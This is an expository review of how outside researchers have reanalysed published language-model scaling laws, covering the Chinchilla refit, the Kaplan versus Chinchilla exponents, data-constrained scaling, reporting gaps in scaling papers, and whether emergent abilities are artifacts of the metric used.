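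Chinchilla's win over Gopher is weak evidence for the exact ratio of training tokens to parameters. The refitted formula predicts a loss of about 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. It also predicts that a 40-billion-parameter model trained on the same compute budget would have beaten Gopher by almost as much. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at that scale. Those runs showed that Gopher was too big for its budget, but they could not show whether 18 or 59 tokens per parameter was better.

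### Distorting the model sizes on purpose

Any errors in the original data carry over into a refit, and the model sizes in the Chinchilla study are ambiguous. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* compares three readings of them. The first is the list of 50 sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues printed. The second comes from the standard formula, which disagrees with the list for all 50 models, by between 3.6% and 15.2%. The third comes from a formula found by trial. It counts five blocks of weights, instead of the usual four, in the part of each layer that handles attention, which lets a model relate tokens to one another. This formula reproduces 44 of the 50 printed sizes, and the largest remaining gap is 8.7%.

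All three readings give a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, and none of the five fitted constants changes significantly. The ratio falls slightly with each tenfold increase in compute, by 0.6 tokens per parameter with the standard formula and by 1.2 with the printed sizes. The uncertainty is too large to favor either estimate of the decline.

The researchers then distorted the sizes deliberately, in four ways, to see how wrong they could be before the result changed.

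| Distortion | Effect on the fit | Effect on tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying every size by the same number | A changes, α stays the same | A different ratio, still the same at every budget |
| Adding the same number to every size | α rises or falls | The ratio drifts as the budget grows |
| Stretching or compressing the range of sizes | α falls or rises | The ratio drifts as the budget grows |
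| Adding random noise to each size | All constants become less certain | A higher ratio, with an interval about ten times as wide at strong noise |

Multiplying every model size by a constant c doesn't change the trend, but it does change the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. By the formula for the optimum, the ratio is proportional to c^(−2α/(α+β)), which is close to 1/c because α and β are nearly equal. If every size were twice the true value, the fitted ratio would be about half the correct one. An error of 15% moves it from 20 to about 17 or 23, which is well within the statistical uncertainty.

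Adding a constant to the parameter counts is more serious because it changes small models far more than large ones. A team could realistically make this kind of error by leaving out the vocabulary parameters, which make up much of a small model and very little of a large one. The researchers added or subtracted up to about 40 million parameters, when the smallest model had 42 million. Over this range, α went from 0.199 to 0.481. With β at about 0.37, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters halves with each tenfold increase in compute at the lower value of α and grows by more than a third at the higher value, so a rule with a constant ratio would hold at only one compute budget.

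The paper concludes that practitioners can still rely on Chinchilla's guidance, which is right for errors of the size found so far in the parameter counts. But the test used the same reconstructed runs and fitting code that Besiroglu and colleagues released, so it doesn't independently confirm that 20 is the correct ratio. It shows that one possible fault in the input doesn't matter much. Distortions that tilt the trend do matter, and their effect is largest far beyond the data, where developers use the law.

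### How firm is 20 to 1?

Besiroglu and colleagues corrected both the constants and the width of the interval, and the corrected interval is wide. At 10²⁶ FLOP and above, their refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10²⁶ FLOP, that range runs from a model of 2 trillion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens to one of 650 billion parameters trained on 26 trillion. If the refit's central estimate of 16 is right, a developer who aimed for 4 would waste about 16% of the compute, and one who aimed for 40 would waste about 7%. These shares are modest, but a run of this size is very expensive, and Besiroglu and colleagues argue that better estimates beforehand would save a meaningful part of the cost.

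Some of the uncertainty comes from their decision to leave out five unusual runs. Their appendix repeats the fit with those runs included and reports that the main conclusions hold, with a best ratio of 25.6 tokens per parameter. The constants printed there don't support this. β rises to 0.452 while α stays at 0.345, which gives a = 0.567 rather than the 0.512 in the same table. At Gopher's budget, these constants give an optimum of about 6 tokens per parameter, though this is only a rough estimate because β is poorly determined in this fit, with a standard error of 0.054. The case against the original law survives, since its 59 is even further from 6 than from Chinchilla's 20. But the close match with Chinchilla's 20 depends on leaving out five runs that nobody outside DeepMind can examine.

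Agreement with Approach 2 is also weaker support than it appears. When Czech and colleagues applied both methods to data from the Chinchilla study and extrapolated to 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, Approach 2's parabolas gave an allocation that wasted 37.9% of the compute, judged by the formula fit. After they removed compute budgets where the tested model sizes were off-centre or the curve was too flat to locate its minimum, the methods agreed more closely, but the waste was still 12.5%.

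The finding that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate has better support, because it doesn't rest on these runs alone. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their IsoFLOP analysis on two other datasets and got a = 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code. Besiroglu and colleagues point to Google's PaLM 2 team, which found roughly equal scaling, and to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found the same but also that better data favoured fewer tokens per parameter. These replications used new models and support the trend more than the ratio of 20, which reflects one company's data and training methods in 2022.

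All of these estimates also assume that a straight line on logarithmic axes continues far beyond the largest models in the data. The highest budget in Approach 2 was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 10²⁶ FLOP is more than 30,000 times larger. The bend in this line that Hoffmann and colleagues reported may be real, even though it is no longer needed to explain why Approach 3 disagreed. If the bend is real, the best models at large budgets are smaller than any of these laws predict.

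### Compute-optimal advice since then

The 2022 study and its 2024 correction estimate how to minimise training loss at a fixed training budget, which is no longer the only goal for many developers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for that goal, and gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. A model uses compute in proportion to its size each time it answers, so a developer with many users may prefer a smaller model that took longer to train.

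In the refit, the optimum at Gopher's compute budget is 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens. A model half that size can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.5 times as many tokens, about 93 per parameter. Training then takes 26% more compute, but the model needs half as much compute for every token it later reads or writes. Only Approach 3 allows this comparison, because it predicts the loss for any combination of size and data, while the other two approaches describe only the optimum. Besiroglu and colleagues consider it the most useful of the three for this reason. For the same reason, errors in its constants affected work unrelated to compute-optimal training.

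The compute optimum still matters for the largest models. Czech and colleagues note that developers often train these near it, while they deliberately train small and medium models for longer. They list Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among the companies that have used Approach 2, which looks simpler and safer than fitting five constants at once. On the points they recovered from Meta's Llama 3 chart, Approach 2 gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the formula. For the budget of Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, the direct fit implies roughly 600 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, or about 16 tokens per parameter. They estimate that the difference costs 6.5% of the training compute, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

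They advise returning to Approach 3 with a safer optimiser. In a test on artificial data, they found that changing A or B near the optimum hardly affected the quality of the fit, while changing α or β affected it strongly. An optimiser can therefore settle the exponents and then stop before it has found A and B, because the fit is barely improving. But once α and β are fixed, ordinary linear regression gives the best E, A and B exactly, so the search covers two numbers instead of five. In the same test, this reduced the ratio between the steepest and flattest directions from 350 billion to about 11, which makes an optimiser much less likely to stop too soon.

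## Errors in other scaling studies and how they spread

Researchers who study scaling often reuse each other's fitted constants, methods and data points. A mistake in any of these can end up in studies whose own experiments were sound.

### Borrowed constants in a law for repeated data

Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), studied what to do when a developer runs out of new text and has to train on the same text several times. Each pass over the text is an epoch. The Chinchilla formula treats every token as new, so they changed it in two places. They replaced the number of tokens with an "effective" number that grows more slowly with each repeat, and they replaced the number of parameters with

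N̂ = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))].

For an oversized model, U is the compute-optimal size for the unique tokens available, and R is the excess over U, measured in multiples of U, so a model ten times as large as U has R = 9. R* is a constant that the team fitted to training runs. If R* is small, extra parameters soon stop counting. At the published value of 5.31, a model ten times as large as U counts as only 5.3 times as large, and no model can count as more than 6.3 times U. This pushed the team's advice towards smaller models trained for more epochs.

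The law also uses the five ordinary Chinchilla constants. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted these to points scraped from the Chinchilla study's IsoFLOP curves for C4, a public web dataset. They had trained their own models on C4 too, but with different preprocessing, training code and rules for splitting text into tokens.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Justin Lovelace and colleagues at Cornell University checked the borrowed constants against the 29 runs in which Muennighoff and colleagues used each token only once. The plain Chinchilla formula should fit these runs well. The table gives R², the share of the variation in loss that a formula explains, where 1 is a perfect fit.

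| | 29 single-epoch runs | Runs with repeated data | All 182 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed constants | 0.711 | 0.306 | 0.445 |
| Borrowed constants plus both corrections, as published | 0.763 | 0.777 | 0.772 |
| Constants refitted to the 29 runs | 0.989 | 0.795 | 0.861 |
| Refitted constants plus refitted corrections | 0.989 | 0.902 | 0.931 |

The new constants match the runs used to fit them better, as any refit would, but they also do much better on the runs with repeated data, which the refit did not use. Without any correction for repetition, they fit those runs slightly better than the published law does.

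In the single-epoch column, the token correction has no effect, so the rise from 0.711 to 0.763 comes entirely from the parameter correction, which shrinks the effective size of the models. The team had already fixed the five baseline constants when they fitted the corrections, so only the corrections could adjust to reduce the gap between predicted and observed losses, and they compensated for errors in the baseline. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted everything, R* rose to 3,294. At that value, a model ten times as large as U counts as 9.99 times as large, so the correction has almost no effect. The exact value of R* means little, because all large values fit about equally well.

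With 25 billion unique tokens, the published law implies training smaller models for more epochs than the Chinchilla formula does, while the refitted law implies training larger models for fewer epochs.

The refit shows that Muennighoff and colleagues' runs don't support their advice. To test the opposite advice, Lovelace and colleagues had to train models. They used their own new law, which adds a penalty for overfitting. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, it gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, while the Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs. The larger model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.73, against 20.44 for the smaller one. However, 500 million tokens is a fiftieth of 25 billion, and the best number of epochs also depends on the training settings. At one budget, stronger weight decay, which limits overfitting by keeping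 parameters small, changed the recommended setup from 3 billion parameters and 2 epochs to 1 billion and 6.

Lovelace and colleagues note that they could do this reanalysis only because Muennighoff and colleagues had published their data and experimental details.

### Parabolas with a misplaced lowest point

Errors can also spread when researchers reuse a method. Approach 2 of the Chinchilla study fits a parabola to each IsoFLOP curve, and teams have since used it for models of driving, DNA and health records. Czech and colleagues show that this approach can give the wrong answer even on artificial data without noise.

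The reason is the shape of the curve. Let N* be the true best model size for some compute budget, and let w be the natural logarithm of N/N*. With compute fixed, the number of tokens falls as N rises, so the Chinchilla formula becomes

L = E + Pe^(−αw) + Qe^(βw),

where P and Q are the penalties for limited size and limited data at the optimum. The slope there is zero, so αP = βQ. If α and β are equal, so are P and Q, and the curve is symmetrical. A parabola fitted to model sizes spaced evenly around the optimum then has its lowest point in the right place. If α is larger than β, the loss rises more steeply towards small models than towards large ones. A parabola can't do this, and the one that fits best has its lowest point too far towards the large models.

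Czech and colleagues derive the exact size of the shift. A simpler approximation comes from ignoring terms beyond w³ and assuming many model sizes spread evenly between w = −h and w = h. The lowest point is then off by about

(α − β)h²/10.

The parabola overestimates the optimal model size, N*, by about 5% when the exponents are those printed in the Chinchilla paper (0.34 and 0.28) and model sizes range from a sixteenth of the optimum to 16 times the optimum. Czech and colleagues simulated 15 model sizes per compute budget and found that the recommended number of tokens was 5.1% too low. The error fell to 0.3% when all sizes were within a factor of two of the optimum.

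This expression does not include the compute budget, E, A or B. So if the tested range is equally wide and well centred at every budget, each estimate of N* is too high by the same factor. On logarithmic axes, this moves the fitted line up without changing its slope, so the intercept is too high but the exponent is still correct.

In practice, the exponent can be wrong as well, because researchers have to guess N* before they choose which sizes to train. Only the intercept is wrong if they miss by the same factor at every budget, but if their guesses get worse as the budget grows, the slope of the line changes too, and the error increases with extrapolation.

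Czech and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 wasted 6.5% of the compute for Meta's largest model, and this second problem probably explains most of that waste. Their direct fit to the Llama 3 points gives almost equal exponents, with β about 0.97 times α. When they simulated data from that fit, with a narrow range of sizes that drifted off centre, the parabola method wasted only 0.2% of compute. When they removed off-centre points and budgets with too flat a curve from the real data, nearly all the waste disappeared.

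The exponents support the same conclusion. The direct fit implies that the best number of tokens grows as C^0.508, while the parabolas give C^0.537. Extrapolated from the middle of the tested budgets to Meta's final run, the higher exponent multiplies the number of tokens by about 1.4, which accounts for most of the 60% difference between the two methods. Unequal values of α and β could not have changed the slope of the line if the sampling had been well centred.

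The 6.5% figure assumes that the direct fit is correct, that the Chinchilla formula still holds at 3,800 times the largest compute budget in the data, and that Meta wanted the lowest loss for its compute. The cost estimate of $1.4 million also assumes a price of $2 per hour for an Nvidia H100 GPU and training at 50% of the chip's peak speed. This estimate appears to be too low. If $1.4 million is 6.5% of the cost, the whole run costs about $21 million, and each GPU would have to perform nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second, which is the H100's full peak for ordinary 16-bit training. At half the peak, as the estimate assumes, 6.5% of the run would cost about $2.8 million.

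### Kaplan against Chinchilla

The best-known disagreement between scaling studies is about how fast model size should grow with training compute, C. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73, while the Chinchilla team found C^0.50. With a thousand times more compute, the first rule makes the model 155 times larger and the second makes it 32 times larger. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), Kaplan and colleagues' law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

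Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the error came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had not matched this decay to the length of each run.

Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song found a different explanation almost entirely by algebra. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, they start from the vocabulary and position parameters that Kaplan and colleagues had left out, known as embeddings. From the model sizes in the Chinchilla paper, they estimate that

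total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N is the count without embeddings. For a model with N = 1 billion, the embeddings add less than 5%. At 10 million they double the total, and at 100,000 they are 22 times as large as the rest of the model. Kaplan and colleagues had studied models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Across that range, the count without embeddings grows much faster than the true size, so the best model size also appears to grow faster.

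To measure the effect, Pearce and Song put this relation into the Chinchilla formula, generated artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range, and fitted a power law to the best ones. The exponent was 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. They then trained five tiny models as a check, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

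This is not a complete explanation of 0.73. Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88, which they adjusted to 0.73 to account for batch size, the amount of text a model processes in each training step. Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce the raw figure and then remove its causes one at a time. This took more than 900 training runs on two text datasets, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters.

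| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the model's last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues had also used the same warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, for every model. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the best total training length for many small models, so these models needed extra tokens just to get through it. Larger compute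 budgets didn't have this problem, so as the budget grew, the best number of tokens seemed to grow slowly and the best model size quickly.

Learning-rate decay, which the Chinchilla team had suspected as the cause, made little difference. The final setup used a constant learning rate and still gave an exponent of about 0.5.

Pearce and Song could count parameters differently using only arithmetic on published numbers. The warmup was harder to study from outside. A figure in Kaplan and colleagues' paper shows that, at many budgets, the best run ended before the warmup finished or soon after, so a careful reader could have suspected a problem. But no published number shows how the small models would have performed with a shorter warmup, so someone had to train them that way to find out.

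The two papers also show that a derivation can match a published figure without finding all its causes. Pearce and Song got from 0.50 to about 0.75 by changing only how parameters are counted and the scale. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the parameter count explains less than half of the drop from about 0.85 to 0.5. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because the models differ in size and the effect of each change may depend on the order in which the changes are made. Still, Pearce and Song identified the largest single cause using almost no compute.

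The experiments also used little compute by industry standards. Each set of runs with a fixed learning-rate schedule took 1.54 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the compute used to train Chinchilla. This was enough because the faults mainly affect small models, but checking whether the Chinchilla law holds at the largest scales would take more.

### What scaling papers leave out

Pearce and Song had enough published detail to work with, which is unusual. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling and counted what each one reported:

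| Papers with... | Number out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the equation | 36 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or checkpoints | 17 |

An outsider who wants to refit the scaling law from any of the other 34 papers has to recover the data from figures or ask the team. Czech and colleagues cite this survey on poorly described fitting procedures, but they list the wrong authors for it in their references.

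To find out how much the missing details matter, Li and colleagues refitted three sets of training runs, changing one choice at a time. One set was the 245 points that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered from the Chinchilla figure. When Li and colleagues started the optimiser from the published Chinchilla constants, it returned nearly the same constants, even though a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. Someone who used the published values as a sensible first guess would therefore have seemed to confirm the faulty law.

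The choice of training runs also affects the fitted optimum. At large budgets, Li and colleagues got an optimum below 18 tokens per parameter when they kept only models with at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only models with at least 22. Either selection would have ruled out the usual answer of 20 before the fitting began.

The extreme case is an experiment in which every model has the same number of tokens per parameter. N and D then rise together, so the data can't separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that laws fitted to such runs predict results at other ratios poorly, with an average R² of 0.78 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.50 for Kaplan and colleagues'. It also found the optimiser problem again in 183 of 900 fits of the Kaplan formula, where the optimiser adjusted the exponents but left the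 other two constants almost at their starting values.

Li and colleagues also had trouble fitting the Kaplan formula. Whatever they changed, their fits implied that the best amount of training data was a single data point. They suspect that part of the difficulty is that Kaplan and colleagues reported so little about their procedure.

### Many theories, one set of points

Because so little data is available, the 245 recovered Chinchilla points have become a standard test set. In 2026, theorists used them to support claims that are hard to reconcile.

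*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, by Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, argues that the Chinchilla formula fits the points poorly. The researchers dropped the same five outliers as Besiroglu and colleagues, fitted several models to 80% of the remaining runs and tested them on the other 20%. A small neural network had just over half the formula's squared error. Fitting a separate curve for each model size cut the error by a factor of six. In these fits the data exponent β mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, so the researchers conclude that it varies with model size.

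Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that general properties of language models determine the exponents, and that β should be one third. They fit the recovered points with β held at that value and find good agreement. They also cite the original estimate of 0.28 and the refit's 0.37 as close to one third. But 0.28 came from an optimiser that stopped too early, so it shouldn't count as evidence. The refit's estimate is about 1.6 standard errors above one third, which is compatible with the theory but also with other values of β.

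The points can't settle the matter, because β changes a lot with the details of the analysis:

| Analysis of the recovered points | β |
|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues, without five outliers | 0.366 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with the outliers | 0.452 |
| Czech and colleagues, 217 runs below 10²¹ FLOP, squared error | 0.459 |
| Czech and colleagues, the same runs, Huber penalty | 0.408 |
| *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, average over model sizes | 0.41 |

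Measurement error limits how much a better formula can improve the fit. The separate curves in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* have a mean squared error of 7.76 × 10⁻⁵, or a typical error of about 0.009. Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses from the figure's colours only to within about 0.01, so a more flexible formula could hardly do better, and some of its advantage may come from fitting errors in those readings. The allocation advice is less sensitive to the choice of fit, since the best model size grows as C^0.48 under the neural network and C^0.51 under the Chinchilla formula.

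Papers that agree after using these points don't independently confirm each other, because they share the same reading errors, missing runs and 2022 training recipe. Citations can hide this. Czech and colleagues assume that the Chinchilla formula is correct and cite *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* as evidence, but that study used the same points and mainly tested errors in the model sizes, not the shape of the formula. Caveats also get lost. Li and colleagues write that, according to the Chinchilla team, the figure includes all the models trained for the paper. But the team trained more than 400, so the 245 recovered points can't be all of them.

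Researchers now have other data. Porian and colleagues released the results of their runs. When Li and colleagues fitted a scaling law to them, most ways of choosing starting points led to nearly the same law. Liu and Gore also tested their theory on Pythia and Farseer, two model families from other teams.

The Farseer data can distinguish between formulas that look equally good on other data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that combines features of the Chinchilla and Kaplan formulas. When fitted to all the Farseer training data, the new law and the Chinchilla formula predict the most distant runs about equally well. When they are fitted to a smaller, L-shaped selection of runs, the new law's error on those distant runs is less than a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's. The comparison includes no such long-range test for the recovered Chinchilla points, on which the Chinchilla formula reaches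 an R² of 0.993.

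## Rescoring the same outputs with another metric

A language model's loss usually falls smoothly as the model grows, which is why scaling laws fit it, but scores on particular tasks improve less smoothly. In 2022, researchers at Google, DeepMind and two universities collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. A year later, three researchers at Stanford argued that these sudden jumps often came from the metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Outside researchers can test this without training a model, by rescoring the same outputs with a different metric.

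### The list of sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As training compute increases, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. The paper argues that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

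OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on one set of arithmetic problems, as did Google's LaMDA models with fewer than 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat chance at any size. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested.

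Most of the cases come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many researchers. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of them by looking at the curves, and counted 67 emergent tasks, 58 that improve smoothly, 45 on which no model beats chance, and 40 that fit none of these groups. For 42 of the 67, the jump came only with PaLM, which has three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters). With so few points, a steady climb and a sudden jump can look the same.

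The sorting is also partly subjective, as they acknowledge. They list the "periodic elements" task as improving smoothly, but Schaeffer and colleagues use it as an example of a published emergent ability.

Wei and colleagues had suspected that the metric contributed to the jumps in score. On six emergent tasks, LaMDA's loss on the correct answers improved even at model sizes where its score was near chance. They concluded that a strict metric can hide progress, but that this was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, partly because multiple-choice tasks showed jumps too.

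### How steady progress turns into a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues start from a model family whose loss per token falls smoothly with size. The probability p of the correct token, which equals e^(−loss), then rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and earns a point only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p × p × ... × p, or

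accuracy ≈ p^L.

The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which is a straight line in p. For an answer of five tokens:

| Probability of each token being right | Accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Each row of the table has one fewer wrong token than the row above it. Accuracy rises by 14 percentage points from the first row to the second, and by 42 from the second to the third.

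A small test set makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model with p = 0.5 should get 3% of answers right, but on a test of 20 questions it will get none right about 53% of the time. With p = 0.3, the true accuracy is 0.24%, and the model will get none right about 78% of the time even on a test of 100 questions. On a graph, it then appears unable to do the task, although it gets an average of 1.5 tokens right in each answer.

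Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, and the formula also assumes that all questions are equally hard. If p is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half, its average is still 0.5, but accuracy is about 30% instead of the 3% the formula gives. The formula therefore works best for uniform tasks, such as adding numbers of a fixed length.

Multiple choice needs a different explanation, because the model only has to pick one option. BIG-Bench's Multiple Choice Grade gives a point if the model's most probable option is the correct one. On a two-option question, raising the probability of the correct option from 0.30 to 0.49 leaves the score at 0, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes such a score as the probability that a hidden continuous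 score exceeds a threshold.

But a benchmark averages over many questions, and the average jumps only if many of them cross the threshold at about the same model size. If some cross early and others late, the average climbs gradually, even though each question is scored as either right or wrong. So for multiple choice, the metric can't fully explain a jump, and something about the task or the models must also make the questions cross at about the same size.

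### Arithmetic through the public API

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3. In March 2023 OpenAI's public API offered it in four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers showed each model two worked examples, then asked it to multiply two two-digit numbers and to add two four-digit numbers.

When they scored the answers by accuracy, the curves for answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test problems and found that all four models scored above chance on accuracy. As the answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas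 predict.

Strictly speaking, only the change of metric is a reanalysis, and the researchers applied it to answers they had collected themselves. The API lacked the 13-billion-parameter model, the size at which Wei and colleagues had placed GPT-3's jump in arithmetic. Each curve has only four points and a gap at that size, so the experiment provides little evidence about how smooth the rise is. It does show that the small models could sometimes solve problems that had seemed beyond them.

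### The 92% figure

For most other model families, the researchers had only the published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if a model family really gains an ability suddenly, the jump should appear under every reasonable metric.

To find jumps, they used a score from the BIG-Bench team that divides the total rise in performance by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes (the square root of the median squared step). The result is 3 if four models' scores rise evenly from 0 to 0.5, and 50 if their scores are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5. By this measure, possible emergent abilities appeared under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics.

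A high emergence score only suggests emergence, so "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also used a list of cases that Jason Wei had annotated by hand. The annotated cases appeared under 4 of the 39 BIG-Bench metrics, and two of those, Multiple Choice Grade and Exact String Match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

How strongly this counts against the two metrics depends on how often BIG-Bench uses them. Comparing them with the full set of 39 treats all metrics as equally common, but some, such as "gender_minority_bias_score", suit very few tasks. If the two metrics also made up 92% of all scored cases, emergence would be exactly as common under them as under the others. The table shows the comparison for other shares.

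| Share of all cases that use the two metrics | Rate of emergence under them, compared with other metrics |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 times as high |
| 80% | 2.9 times as high |
| 90% | 1.3 times as high |
| 95% | 0.6 times as high |

The true share is probably high. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, describes two ways to run a BIG-Bench task. The model either writes an answer or chooses among options, and the obvious metrics for these are Exact String Match and Multiple Choice Grade. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks in general, found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part and 40.7% used it alone. Only 20.9% used a metric that gives partial credit for a near miss. Neither paper counts the metrics within BIG-Bench. The BIG-Bench repository is public, so an outsider could count them, but until someone does, the 92% figure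 is weak evidence.

Performance often improves smoothly even under strict metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models on a smaller set of tasks, 12 datasets all scored by exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. Performance improved steadily from the start on eight of them and stayed flat before rising on the other four.

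In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) misread the figure as showing that 8% of BIG-Bench's breakthrough tasks remain emergent. The remaining 8% are the cases that appeared under other metrics, not cases that stayed emergent when the metric changed.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some curves will by chance look like jumps. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but the figures they give (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000, and the real number must be lower because no task needs all the metrics. The warning still applies with the smaller number.

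### Rescoring LaMDA

LaMDA was the exception among the closed models because BIG-Bench had published the model's outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues could therefore rescore those outputs, changing only the metric.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" took tasks on which LaMDA's Multiple Choice Grade jumps and rescored them with the Brier score, which made the jumps disappear. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability that the model gives to the correct option, so lower is better. Probabilities of 0.30, 0.49 and 0.51 give Brier scores of 0.49, 0.26 and 0.24, so the score doesn't jump when the probability passes 0.5.

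Du and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same graphs. They point out that a Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. For example, take questions with four options, each correct equally often, and a Brier score that sums the squared errors across all options. A model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. The second model has the better (lower) score because it is less overconfident, though neither has learned to answer the questions.

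The fair comparison is therefore with a guess that gives every option equal probability. The LaMDA graphs cover four tasks, with 2, 2, 4 and 5 options. Du and colleagues calculate that such a guess would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, assuming that the Stanford researchers divided the scores by the number of options. By this standard, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing.

If that is right, the smooth part of each curve mostly shows small models becoming less confident in wrong answers, and the ability still appears only at the largest size. But with only one model above the line, we can't tell whether the ability appeared suddenly. Du and colleagues also had to infer how the graph was scaled, because its values otherwise seemed too low. Anyone could check this by recomputing the scores from the published outputs, so settling this part of the dispute doesn't require new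 models.

### Making jumps on purpose

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create emergent abilities in small image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden jumps. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. Then they changed the metric to the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff. With some cutoffs, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

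"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports similar curves for networks that classify handwritten digits and characters, when a network earns a point only for getting a whole set right. A network that reads 80% of digits correctly will get ten in a row right about 11% of the time, and one that reads 95% correctly will do so about 60% of the time.

These experiments used newly trained models, so they aren't reanalysis. They show that a metric can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump, but not that this happened with any particular language model.

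Schaeffer and colleagues narrowed their claim over time. Their May 2023 preprint says that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". The final version, which won an Outstanding Paper award at the NeurIPS conference that year, says it is "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions say that language models might still have emergent abilities.

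### Does the strict metric matter more?

Jason Wei replied to the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that performance on some tasks looks smooth under another metric, but argues that the strict metric is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit is arbitrary and does little to show whether the model can add.

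This is compatible with the p^L argument. If a job requires every step to be right, a model can go from useless to useful over a small range of p, even if p itself never changes suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. They recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, and large test sets for anyone who prefers a strict metric.

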